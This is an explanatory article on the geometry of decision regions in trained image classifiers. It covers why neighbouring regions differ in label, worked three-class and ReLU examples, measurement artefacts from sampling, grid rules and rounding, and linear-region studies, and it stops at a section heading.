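# Why neighbouring decision regions in trained image classifiers so often carry different class labels

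## What a decision region is and when two regions are neighbours

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Because it returns a label for every possible picture, it divides the space of all pictures into decision regions, each with a single label. The borders between these regions are called decision boundaries. Regions that touch nearly always have different labels, and this follows partly from the definition of a region. Most research on the pattern concerns neural networks, which are classifiers that learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks can have many decision regions, and the boundaries can lie very close to ordinary photographs.

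### Images as points, labels as the largest score

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 32×32-pixel image has 3,072 numbers, and a 224×224-pixel image, a common input size for photograph classifiers, has 150,528. If we treat each number as a coordinate, the image is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 (Stanford CS231n lecture slides, *Image Classification*, 2025), so there are finitely many 32×32 images, each an isolated point on a grid. Whether two images are connected depends on the points between them. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) therefore treat the classifier as a function on all arrays of real numbers, and accept that many of these arrays look like no natural image or fall outside the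 pixel range.

For each input, the classifier computes a score for each class, also called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. Stanford CS231n gives an example with four pixel values, 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes. Each class has four weights and a constant, and its score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus the constant. Cat gets −96.8, dog 437.9 and ship 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out ship's constant of −1.2), so the label is dog. A neural network has many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the scores, but its last step is the same. Many classifiers then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't move the borders between regions.

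The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes the boundary between classes *i* and *j* as the set of inputs where their scores are equal. In a space of *d* dimensions, this set is a surface of dimension *d* − 1, like a curve in a plane or a sheet in a room. The parts of the surface where a third class outscores both are not decision boundary, because a tie between *i* and *j* there does not affect the label.

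Inputs exactly on the boundary, where classes tie for the highest probability, need a labelling convention. Under one definition in *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016), a class's region includes every point where that class's probability equals the maximum, so a tied point belongs to more than one class. Software typically outputs whichever tied class comes first in its list. For the geometry, it is simplest to leave tied points unlabelled and count them as part of the boundary.

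### Class sets, decision regions and linear regions

All the inputs that a classifier gives the same label form that label's class set, which may be in one piece or several. Each piece is a decision region, a largest connected set of inputs with the same predicted label. "Connected" means that a continuous path within the set joins any two of its points, and "largest" means that no more points can be added without disconnecting the set or including a different label.

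*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a class set and a decision region with a deer that has to tell toxic leaves from edible ones. The toxic leaves are green and straight or red and curved, and the edible ones are green and curved or red and straight. With colour along one axis and curvature along the other, each kind of leaf fills two diagonally opposite quarters of the plane, so there are two class sets and four decision regions.

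Two regions are neighbours when they share a piece of border with one dimension fewer than the space, which in a plane means a stretch of line. The two toxic quarters touch only at the point in the middle, so they are not neighbours. Each toxic quarter has two neighbours, and both are edible.

Linear regions are defined without reference to class labels. They belong to ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input when that input is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). A linear region is a set of inputs on which every unit keeps its on or off state. Within it, the class scores are affine, meaning weighted sums of the pixel values plus constants, as in the four-pixel example. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how class labels can divide a linear region further. Crossing from one linear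 region into the next changes the formula for the scores but may well leave the same class with the highest score. Neighbouring linear regions can therefore share a label, and nothing below about neighbours applies to them.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Fawzi and colleagues use "classification region" for a class set. Swaminathan and Akgün use "decision region" for the same thing, as does the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). However, *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) uses "classification region" for a connected piece. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, count connected pieces too, but they also use "decision region" for the whole window of the plane in which they count them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*,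 use "decision region" both for a connected piece and for the larger set whose pieces they count.

Fawzi and colleagues report that deep networks have connected regions, while Somepalli and colleagues report that some networks have regions fragmented into many small pieces. These findings need not contradict each other, because the first is about class sets in the full input space and the second is about the pieces visible in a flat cut through that space.

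### Why neighbouring decision regions differ in label

A classifier might label the points along a straight line through the input space cat, then dog, then cat again. The line then has three decision regions and two borders, and the label changes at each border. The two cat regions are not neighbours because the dog region lies between them. If the dog region shrank to nothing, the cat regions would merge into one with no border, since adjacent stretches with the same label form a single region.

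The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions, provided the scores are continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the input changes the scores as little as one likes. Ordinary neural networks have continuous scores.

Suppose two distinct decision regions, *A* and *A′*, both have label *a* and share a piece of border. Let *p* be any point on that piece, and let the lead of *a* be its score minus the highest score of any other class. The lead is positive throughout *A*, which contains points arbitrarily close to *p*, so by continuity the lead at *p* is either positive or zero.

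If the lead is positive at *p*, then by continuity it stays positive throughout some small ball around *p*, so every point in the ball has label *a*. The ball is connected, and it contains points of both *A* and *A′* because *p* lies on the border of both. A path can therefore run from *A* through the ball into *A′* without changing label. This makes *A* and *A′* parts of the same region, which contradicts the assumption that they are distinct.

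If *a* has a positive lead at even one point on the shared border, the two regions join. They stay separate only if the lead is exactly zero at every point of that border, while *a* leads on both sides. This requires some other score to rise until it ties with *a*'s along the whole border, then fall back without overtaking it.

Such a surface is easy to write down. On a line with coordinate *x*, let the cat score be *x*² and the dog score be 0. The cat score is higher everywhere except at *x* = 0, where the two scores tie, so there are two cat regions with a border between them. (On a line, a single point is a border of the right dimension.) A small change to the dog score in either direction removes this border. If the dog score is −0.01, the cat score is higher everywhere and there is only one cat region. If it is 0.01, the dog score is higher between −0.1 and 0.1, so the regions are cat,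 dog, cat, and neighbours have different labels.

In a ReLU network, adding a constant to the dog score removes every touching tie between cat and dog, except for finitely many values of the constant. The cat score minus the dog score is a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces, and a touching tie is a local minimum where this function equals zero. An affine piece can contain a local minimum only if the function is constant along the whole piece, or along the face, edge or corner where the minimum lies, so the local minima take only finitely many values. Adding a constant to the dog score shifts all these values by the same amount, so only finitely many constants make one of them exactly zero.

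Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, prove a similar general result for networks with one output, which separate two classes. They show that almost all ReLU networks are "generic and transversal", which means roughly that the surfaces involved cross cleanly rather than just touch. The theorem does not directly address touching ties, but it gives the same reason to regard them as exceptional.

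When two neighbouring regions seem to share a label, someone has probably either drawn the regions by a finer criterion than the label, such as the full ranking of the scores, or sampled too coarsely to detect a thin region between them.

### What remains to be measured

Neighbouring decision regions thus differ in label almost by definition. Wang and colleagues make this part of their definition by requiring that adjacent regions in a division belong to different classes. It holds for a linear classifier like the four-pixel one, which has at most one region per class, and would hold equally for a network that cut the same space into millions of regions, so we learn almost nothing about a particular classifier from it. An experiment can find out how many regions there are, how large they are, and how close their borders lie to real images.

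A space of 3,072 dimensions is too large to survey point by point, so researchers usually count regions on a slice, which is a line segment or a plane cut through the input space, usually through a few real images. Li and colleagues use either the segment between two training images *x*₁ and *x*₂, made up of the points α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂ with α between 0 and 1, or the triangle with three training images at its corners. They also note that two pieces that are separate on the slice may be joined by a path that leaves it. In the cat, dog, cat example, the two cat stretches could be parts of a single region of the full space that bends around the dog region.

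The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. Croce and colleagues give a formula for linear classifiers, which divides the winning class's score lead over each rival by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and takes the smallest result. In the four-pixel example, dog leads cat by 534.7 and ship by 377.15. The boundary with cat is about 149 away and the boundary with ship about 142, so the margin is about 142.

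Here the nearest boundary depends on which pixel values are allowed. The nearest point on the ship boundary has three negative pixel values, and with these weights ship never scores higher than dog when all four values are zero or more. If values must lie between 0 and 255, the nearest boundary is the one with cat, at a distance of about 165.

"Margin" has other meanings. Li and colleagues distinguish distance in input space from the output-space margin, which is the difference between scores. Doubling the weights in a network's last layer doubles that difference without moving any boundary. Somepalli and colleagues measure the average distance to the boundary in random directions, which is never shorter than the distance in the direction where the boundary is closest and may be much longer.

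An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that its predicted label changes. The smallest change that does this to a given image is in the worst direction, and its length is the image's margin. Croce and colleagues note that, for standard networks, this margin is very small for almost any natural input.

Swaminathan and Akgün warn against inferring from small margins that the space is full of tiny regions, because an image can lie close to the boundary even when the set of inputs with its label is large and connected. For example, a region shaped like a thin sheet is connected, but all of its points are near the border. Conversely, a chessboard with very large squares has many regions, though most of its points are far from any edge.

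## Why some neighbours share a label: a three-class example worked by hand

In a three-class classifier, neighbouring regions can share a label when the borders follow the full ranking of the scores. Confidence thresholds, sampling and rounding can also make neighbours appear to share a label.

### Six rankings and three labels

Suppose a classifier takes points (*x*, *y*) in a plane and computes three scores: *x* for cat, *y* for dog and 0 for ship. At the point (3, 1) the scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the label is cat and the full ranking is cat, dog, ship.

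The ranking can change only where two scores are equal. Cat and dog tie on the line *x* = *y*, cat and ship on the line *x* = 0, and dog and ship on the line *y* = 0. These lines all pass through the origin and cut the plane into six sectors, one for each way of ranking three classes. An anticlockwise trip round the origin from (3, 1) crosses six borders:

| Border | Ranking before | Ranking after | Places that swap | Label |
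|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = *y*, both positive | cat, dog, ship | dog, cat, ship | first and second | cat to dog |
| *x* = 0, *y* positive | dog, cat, ship | dog, ship, cat | second and third | stays dog |
| *y* = 0, *x* negative | dog, ship, cat | ship, dog, cat | first and second | dog to ship |
| *x* = *y*, both negative | ship, dog, cat | ship, cat, dog | second and third | stays ship |
| *x* = 0, *y* negative | ship, cat, dog | cat, ship, dog | first and second | ship to cat |
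| *y* = 0, *x* positive | cat, ship, dog | cat, dog, ship | second and third | stays cat |

The label changes at every other border, and each line is a decision boundary on only one side of the origin. On *x* = *y*, for example, cat and dog tie for first when both scores are positive. When both are negative, they tie for second, behind ship's score of 0. Erasing the three borders where the label stays the same merges the six sectors into three decision regions, one per class, and each borders the other two.

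Croce and colleagues give the general form: wherever the scores are affine, an input has a given label if it satisfies one inequality for each rival class. Here cat has the highest score where *x* ≥ *y* and *x* ≥ 0. Each inequality holds on one side of a flat surface, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex piece, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Neither inequality compares dog with ship, so crossing the border between the two cat sectors doesn't change the label.

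Confusing the two kinds of border would also give the wrong margin. The nearest ranking border to (3, 1) is *y* = 0, at a distance of 1, but the label is still cat on the other side, at (3, −1). The nearest decision boundary is *x* = *y*, about 1.41 away.

### More than three classes

Ten classes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Barring coincidences, such as two classes that always have identical scores, exactly two scores tie at a typical point on a border between rankings. These two classes must be adjacent in the ranking, because any score between theirs would also have to tie. Crossing the border therefore swaps two adjacent classes.

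With *C* classes there are *C* − 1 kinds of swap between adjacent ranks, from first with second down to the last two. Only the swap of first with second changes the label. That is one kind in two for three classes, one in nine for ten, and one in 999 for a thousand.

These fractions count kinds of swap, not the share of borders in a trained network where the label changes. For example, if *x* runs from −1 to 1 along a line and the three scores are *x*, −*x* and 10, the only ranking border is at *x* = 0. The lower two scores swap there, so the label never changes. If we replace 10 with −10, the top two scores swap at that border instead, so the label changes. In a trained network, the share depends on the learned scores and has to be measured.

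The classifier ranks the classes for each input, but whoever measures the regions decides which changes in ranking count as borders. Somepalli and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* all group inputs by the top class alone, so swaps lower in the ranking cannot affect their region counts.

### Confidence thresholds

Some programs accept a label only when its softmax probability reaches a threshold, say 0.9. Suppose the inputs lie along a line with coordinate *t*, the classes are cat and dog, and cat's score exceeds dog's by 1 + *t*². Cat's probability is then about 0.73 at *t* = 0 and 0.99 at *t* = ±2. It reaches 0.9 near *t* = ±1.09, where cat's lead is about 2.2. Cat has the higher score everywhere, so the line is a single decision region, but the inputs that reach the threshold form two separate pieces with a band of below-threshold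 cat inputs between them.

When the threshold is above 0.5, the top class is the same on both sides of any confident region's border. At the edge of a confident cat region, cat's probability equals the threshold. Since the probabilities add up to 1, every other class is below 0.5 there, so cat must still be the top class just beyond the edge. Two confident regions with different labels can therefore never touch.

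If the program gives no answer below the confidence threshold, the low-confidence band is one of the classifier's regions, with "no answer" as its label, so neighbouring regions again have different labels. If a researcher applies the threshold only to make a plot, the band is a product of the measurement. Somepalli and colleagues shade their plots by confidence, so a reader might mistake a pale stripe inside one colour for a border. Their region count ignores the shading, and the other two papers' counts don't use a confidence threshold either.

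### Regions that meet at a point

Let cat's score be *xy* and dog's score 0. The label is cat in the two quarters of the plane where *x* and *y* have the same sign, and dog in the other two. The cat quarters touch only at the origin, and sharing a single point is not enough to make them neighbours. A looser definition that accepted any contact would make them neighbours with the same label.

This contact is a property of the classifier, but a small change in score removes it. If cat's score is *xy* + 0.01, the origin is labelled cat and the two cat quarters join through a gap about 0.28 wide. If the score is *xy* − 0.01, the dog quarters join instead. Either change reduces the number of regions from four to three. The point where cat, dog and ship meet in the three-class example is more stable, because adding small constants to the scores only moves it.

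At an exact crossing, the number of regions also depends on how we label ties. Li and colleagues define a region as a set of points connected by paths along which the label never changes, and they assign every input exactly one label. The origin is therefore either cat or dog, and a path through it connects the two quarters of that class. This gives three regions, whereas leaving tied points unlabelled gives four. The fragmentation score of Somepalli and colleagues has the same ambiguity because it also counts path-connected pieces. Neither count is likely to change much in practice, because a sampled point will rarely land on an exact crossing.

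### Sides and corners on a grid

Researchers usually sample a plane at the points of a grid and then join neighbouring points with the same label. Suppose four grid points form a square, with labels A B in the top row and B A in the bottom row. If only horizontal and vertical neighbours can join, there are four regions. If diagonal neighbours can also join, there are two.

This difference comes entirely from the measurement, and both answers are wrong here. Sampling either *xy* + 0.01 or *xy* − 0.01 at the four points where *x* and *y* are each 1 or −1 produces this pattern, and both classifiers have three regions. The corner rule joins the A points along one diagonal and the B points along the other. Both joins can't be right, because continuous paths along the two diagonals would have to cross, and the crossing point can't have both labels.

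A thin slanted region makes the discrepancy larger. On a 30×30 grid, suppose a narrow strip of dog runs from corner to corner through an area of cat, and only the 30 points on the diagonal fall inside it. The classifier has three regions. The side rule isolates every dog point and gives 32 regions, 30 of dog and two of cat. The corner rule joins the dog points into one region, but it also joins the cat points across the strip, so it gives only two regions in total.

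Software may let the user choose which points count as neighbours. Documentation on the website Tessl describes a function that finds which labelled areas of an array touch. For a two-dimensional array, the user can choose 4 neighbours per point (sides only) or 8 (sides and corners). For a three-dimensional array, the options are 6, 18 or 26, and the default of 26 includes contact at corners.

Li and colleagues count with a breadth-first search. The program starts at an unmarked grid point, marks neighbouring points with the same label, and continues outward from those until it finds no more, then adds one to the count. Their pseudocode doesn't specify whether diagonal points are neighbours, and this choice could affect their counts on planes. It cannot affect their main experiments, which use line segments, because a point on a line has at most one neighbour on each side.

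Somepalli and colleagues count regions with a watershed method, an image-processing technique that grows areas outwards from starting points until they meet. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* counts sets of connected points. Neither description says how to treat points that touch only at a corner. Using one rule throughout makes comparisons between networks fairer, but the error still depends on how many thin, slanted regions each network has.

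### Strips between the sample points

Coarse sampling can miss a region. For example, along a segment with coordinate *t* from 0 to 1, dog's score minus cat's might be −1 up to *t* = 0.500, rise linearly to 0.5 at *t* = 0.501, fall linearly back to −1 at *t* = 0.502 and stay there. The label is then dog only between about *t* = 0.5007 and *t* = 0.5013, so the segment has three regions, labelled cat, dog and cat.

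With 200 evenly spaced points, the ones nearest the strip are at about 0.4975 and 0.5025. Both are labelled cat, so the program counts one region. With 500 points, one happens to fall at about 0.5010, and the program finds all three regions. The classifier has the strip in both cases, but the 200-point sample misses it. Any count based on sampled points can miss regions this way, including the counts in all three papers.

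Li and colleagues tested how much the spacing matters. Their mean count was 2.74 with 50 points per segment and 2.78 with 200, 300 and 500. On planes the mean was 2.76 for a 10×10 grid and 2.78 for every grid from 30×30 to 50×50. If very thin strips had covered much of these slices, finer spacing would have hit more of them and the mean would probably have kept rising. The test is weaker evidence for highly fragmented networks. Some in the same paper average close to 20 regions, and a spacing fine enough for three may be too coarse for 20.

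On a plane, coarse sampling can also make the count too high. Suppose a very thin dog region crosses a 30×30 grid, rising one row every four columns, and contains a grid point only in every fourth column. The grid then shows the region as eight isolated dog points. The cat points connect around them, so the program counts nine regions instead of three, whether or not it treats diagonally adjacent points as connected.

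Sampling is unnecessary for some networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that divides a line segment into pieces on which the network is affine. For the strip above, the pieces would meet at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and solving one linear equation on each side of 0.501 would give the two borders exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the algorithm to find the decision boundaries of a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where earlier work had sampled finitely many points.

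*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does the same for planes. It cuts a polygon along the lines where units in the network's first layer switch on or off, then cuts each piece again for the next layer, and so on to the output. Finding 1,000 linear regions took about seven minutes for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters.

Both methods need a network made of affine pieces, such as a ReLU network. Somepalli and colleagues also study a vision transformer, a network that uses softmax to relate patches of an image. Softmax is curved, so neither method applies directly to the transformer. Sampling works for any classifier that returns a label.

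### Exact ties from rounding

When scores are exact real numbers, adding a small constant will usually break a tie that separates two regions with the same label. But computers round numbers, which can turn near ties into exact ones over a whole band of inputs.

Let cat's score be 0.2 + *x*² and dog's score 0, so that cat leads everywhere. If the program rounds scores to whole numbers, cat's score becomes 0 wherever *x* is between about −0.55 and 0.55, and the two classes tie there. Lowering dog's score to −0.01 doesn't break the tie, because −0.01 also rounds to 0. If we leave ties unlabelled, the tied band separates two cat regions. If the program picks the first tied class in its list, there is a single cat region when cat is listed first, and three regions (cat, dog, cat) when dog is.

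Saturation has a similar effect. Some classifiers convert each score *s* separately into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), which approaches 1 as the score grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, scores of 20 and 30 both give exactly 1, so the two classes tie. Comparing the scores before converting them avoids this tie.

Rounding is part of the classifier if the program computes its label from the rounded scores, and part of the measurement if a researcher rounds them only for storage or plotting. The three sampling procedures record one label per point, so they would count a band where scores tie under whichever label the software assigned. This should matter little when the software compares scores at full precision, but it could matter for networks that use very low-precision numbers.

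Croce and colleagues exclude ties from their definition of robustness by assuming that each starting input has a unique label. Humayun and colleagues compute borders without sampling, but they describe their method as exact up to machine precision, so a strip narrower than the rounding error could still disappear.

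## The linear regions of a ReLU network

The linear regions of a ReLU network meet where one of its units switches on or off. These borders almost never coincide with the borders between decision regions, where the label changes.

### A network with three units

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two units in its first layer. The first unit outputs *u*, which equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs *v*, which depends on *y* in the same way. The lines *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 cut the plane into four quarters, one for each combination of the two units being on or off.

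A third unit, in the second layer, receives *u* + *v* − 2 and outputs *w*. Where *x* and *y* are both positive, it switches on at the slanted line *x* + *y* = 2. Where *y* is negative, *v* is 0, so the unit switches on at the vertical line *x* = 2. Where *x* is negative, *u* is 0, so it switches on at the horizontal line *y* = 2. These pieces form one continuous line that bends at (2, 0) and (0, 2), where it crosses the borders of the first two units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes such bends as a general feature of later layers.

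Let cat's score be *u* + *v* − 0.9*w* and dog's score always 1. The third unit splits three of the four quarters, which makes seven linear regions:

| Units 1, 2 and 3 | Inputs | Cat's score | Labels inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | *x* < 0, *y* < 0 | 0 | dog |
| on, off, off | 0 < *x* < 2, *y* < 0 | *x* | dog and cat |
| off, on, off | *x* < 0, 0 < *y* < 2 | *y* | dog and cat |
| on, on, off | *x* > 0, *y* > 0, *x* + *y* < 2 | *x* + *y* | dog and cat |
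| on, off, on | *x* > 2, *y* < 0 | 0.1*x* + 1.8 | cat |
| off, on, on | *x* < 0, *y* > 2 | 0.1*y* + 1.8 | cat |
| on, on, on | *x* > 0, *y* > 0, *x* + *y* > 2 | 0.1(*x* + *y*) + 1.8 | cat |

The decision boundary, *u* + *v* = 1, also has two bends. All the dog inputs lie on one side and all the cat inputs on the other, so there are only two decision regions across the seven linear regions.

Each unit contributes one linear inequality to each linear region, so the region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides called faces. Crossing a face flips the state of one unit. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues use this to find a region's neighbours. They flip one unit at a time and use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear inequalities, to check whether any input produces the new combination of on and off states.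 In the three-unit network, all three flips from "on, on, off" lead to a neighbour. From "off, off, off" only two do, because the third unit cannot switch on while *u* and *v* are both 0. Xu and colleagues also trained a two-input network with 20 units in one layer. It had 91 linear regions within a square, and their example region had four neighbours.

In deeper networks, Xu and colleagues call two regions adjacent only if every unit before the last layer has the same state in both. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, count any two regions that share a face as adjacent, which is what "neighbour" means here.

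Two neighbouring regions can have different unit states but the same formula for the scores. If we changed the weight −0.9 to −1, cat's score would be exactly 2 in all three regions where the third unit is on. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) mentions another case, in which a whole layer outputs zero. However, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the formulas differ for almost all weights, provided that, in both regions, every layer has at least one unit on.

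### What happens to the label at a face

The path from "on, on, off" into "on, off, off" crosses a face at (1.5, 0). Cat's score is *x* + *y* on one side and *x* on the other, but both formulas give 1.5 at that point. Cat's score is therefore 0.5 higher than dog's there, and the label is cat on both sides.

The same holds for any ReLU network because, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) points out, a network composed of continuous functions is continuous. As with decision regions, a class that strictly leads at a point on the border also leads just beyond it on both sides, so the label can change at a face only where the top two scores tie.

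Suppose two neighbouring linear regions each have a single label throughout, *a* in the first and *b* in the second. Class *a* has the highest score everywhere in the first region, and the scores are continuous, so no class outscores *a* on the shared face. By the same argument, no class outscores *b* there. If *a* and *b* are different classes, their scores must therefore be equal at every point of the face.

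Raising dog's score from 1 to 2 produces such a tie. Cat's score is below 2 wherever the third unit is off and above 2 wherever it is on, so the decision boundary coincides with the third unit's border. A dog score of 1.99 would instead put the boundary at *u* + *v* = 1.99, inside the regions where the unit is off, and a score of 2.01 would put it at *u* + *v* = 2.1, inside the regions where the unit is on.

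Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, gives a general reason to treat these ties as exceptional. Masden defines the decision boundary of a one-output network as the set where the output is zero, just as a unit's border is the set where the unit's input is zero. For almost all weights, each such quantity that is zero throughout a piece of the space lowers the dimension of that piece by one. A face has only one dimension fewer than the space, and the unit that switches there already accounts for it, so the output cannot also be zero along the whole face. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between any two scores.

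The label normally changes inside a linear region, where the decision boundary cuts through it. In Xu and colleagues' plots of their two-input networks, the boundary is a straight line inside each linear region it enters, continues without a gap into the next one, and misses many linear regions altogether. Croce and colleagues' robustness guarantees also rely on the boundaries being flat within a linear region.

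### How many neighbours a linear region has

Gaines and Bi prove that a linear region has at most 2*d* neighbours on average, where *d* is the number of inputs. This holds for almost all weights in any fully connected ReLU network, meaning one in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the average is at most 1,568. In the three-unit network, nine faces separate the seven regions. Each face adds one neighbour to each of the two regions it separates, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6. The limit for its two inputs is 4.

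The proof removes one unit at a time, starting with the last layer. Each face belongs to two regions, so an average of at most 2*d* neighbours means an average of at most *d* faces per region. Without its third unit, the example has four regions and four faces, which is within the limit of two faces per region. Putting the unit back splits three regions in two, which adds three regions. It also adds five faces, three along the unit's own border and two from existing faces that the border cuts in half. The limit allows six new faces for three new regions, so it still holds.

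In general, if the new unit's border consists of *p* flat pieces and cuts *q* existing faces in two, the unit adds *p* regions and *p* + *q* faces. The limit still holds if *p* + *q* ≤ *dp*, or equivalently *q* ≤ (*d* − 1)*p*. The last inequality is the original claim in one dimension fewer, applied to the unit's border instead of the whole space. Gaines and Bi can therefore argue by induction on both the number of units and the number of dimensions. In one dimension, the claim holds because an interval has at most two ends.

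Even in small networks, the average number of neighbours per region is close to the limit of 2*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units on artificial data. They found about five million linear regions per network, with an average of 9.80 neighbours per region against a limit of 10. Individual regions can have more than 2*d* neighbours, but never more than the number of hidden units, because each unit contributes at most one face to a region.

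Gaines and Bi also prove an upper bound on how many faces a path must cross between any two linear regions. If the network has ℓ layers and the widest has *m* units, (*m* + 1)^ℓ crossings are enough, however many inputs there are. With one layer, a straight path crosses each unit's border at most once. With two layers, the path visits at most *m* + 1 of the pieces into which the first layer divides the input space. The second layer's borders are flat inside each piece, so the path needs to cross each of them at most once per piece. The same argument applies to each further layer.

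In experiments on networks with four layers of 16 units, increasing the number of inputs from two to five raised the number of linear regions from about 2,100 to about five million. The estimated number of crossings between the two most distant regions stayed between 71 and 82, far below the upper bound of 83,521.

Limiting how many faces a straight path can cross also limits how many times the label can change along it. Within one linear region, every class score changes linearly along the path, so with ten classes the label can change at most nine times before the path reaches the next face. For three layers of 1,024 units, however, the bound on crossings is over a billion, which is too large to be a useful limit on label changes between two images.

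Linear regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours. Gaines and Bi found this in two image classifiers and a model of house prices, where regions with data often had more than 2*d* neighbours. They analysed only the last layers of each image classifier, which took 5 inputs for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), so the image results do not describe regions of pixel space. For CIFAR-10 and the house prices they could not list every region, so they stopped after eight million and then added the regions around sampled data points.

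Gaines and Bi do not yet have a full explanation. Size may be part of the reason, since a large region is more likely to contain a data point and may also have more faces. In the two image classifiers, regions with data were also more often unbounded. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its small regions between the classes, where it has to draw the decision boundary, and leave the data in the outer regions.

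### Other classes in the linear region around an image

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for decision boundaries inside the linear regions around real images. They trained fully connected MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 units in three versions. One was plain, one used batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit to a standard mean and spread, and one used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained each version at two learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights). All six networks labelled between 97.5% and 98.3% of the test images correctly.

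For each of 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu held all 3,072 units in the states that the image produced and kept the pixels within their allowed range. Inside this linear region they searched, for each of the ten digits, for the input with the highest softmax probability of that digit. If the network gave that input the digit as its label, they counted the digit as present. Each class fills at most one convex piece of a linear region, so the number of classes is also the number of pieces. They repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, in which most units see only a small patch of the image. The average numbers of classes found were:

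| Networks | Learning rate | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.001 | 1.116 | 1.083 | 1.012 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0001 | 8.766 | 2.622 | 1.048 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 7.811 | 9.984 | 2.901 |

In the plain MNIST network with the lower learning rate, the linear region around a typical test digit contained almost nine of the ten classes. Zhang and Wu compared this with a conjecture by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that two points in the same linear region are unlikely to have different labels. The conjecture fits the MNIST networks with dropout well and the plain one with the lower learning rate badly, although their accuracies are almost the same. Batch normalisation reduced the number of classes per region on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

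Zhang and Wu's search can miss a class, although they treat it as exact. For example, a digit might be the most probable class at one input, with a probability of 0.34 against 0.33 for each of two other digits, but reach its highest probability, 0.47, at a second input where another digit has 0.53. The search would check only the second input and record the first digit as absent. The averages are therefore lower bounds.

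Even when the linear region around an image contains a second class, the decision boundary can be far from the image. With pixel values between −1 and 1, opposite corners of the MNIST input space are 56 apart. In the plain network with the lower learning rate, the farthest of the ten inputs the search returned was on average 23.8 from the test image. With batch normalisation, the average was 7.6, which suggests smaller linear regions.

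If the linear region around an image has only one label, the decision boundary must pass through other regions. On MNIST, Zhang and Wu found some of these by moving from a test image towards the average image of another class until the label changed. These regions were usually narrower than those around the test images, meaning that the largest ball that fits inside them was smaller. Dropout made them even narrower.

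Zhang and Wu also compared each image's linear region with others nearby. From each image they moved up to 0.2 in 100 random directions, chosen so that no score changes until the path leaves the image's own region. In every new region they computed the gradient of the top class's lead over the second, the direction in which that lead grows fastest. These gradients pointed in much the same direction as the gradient at the image, though slightly less so with batch normalisation. Black and colleagues later expected nearby linear regions in general to have similarly aligned gradients.

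The paths run at right angles to the gradient at the image, so similar gradients mean that the lead hardly changes along the paths. The nearby regions therefore probably have the same label as the image where the paths enter them, but Zhang and Wu report only the gradients.

### Counting how often neighbours agree

A literature search found no published count of how often neighbouring linear regions have the same label. Listing all the linear regions of a large network is impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region, so no known method is fast in every case.

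A tally would also need a rule for labelling linear regions that contain several classes, such as using the label of one sample point in each region. In the three-unit network, with dog's score back at 1, three regions contain both cat and dog. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs share a label if all three sample points fall on the dog side of the boundary, seven if all three fall on the cat side, and only four if the point in "on, on, off" falls on the dog side and the other two on the cat side.

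If we instead compare labels immediately on either side of each face, continuity ensures that they agree except where the top two scores tie. Agreement would then be close to 100% for almost any ReLU network, so we would learn nothing about training from it.

The share of linear regions that contain a decision boundary doesn't depend on such a rule. In the example, it is three out of seven. Zhang and Wu's averages give partial information about this share for the linear regions around test images.

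## Paths and loops between images of the same class

A classifier with 1,000 classes might have only 1,000 decision regions, one per class, or it might have many millions. To find out, researchers take two inputs with the same label and look for a continuous path between them along which the label never changes. If such a path exists, both inputs lie in the same decision region.

### Finding a path between two images

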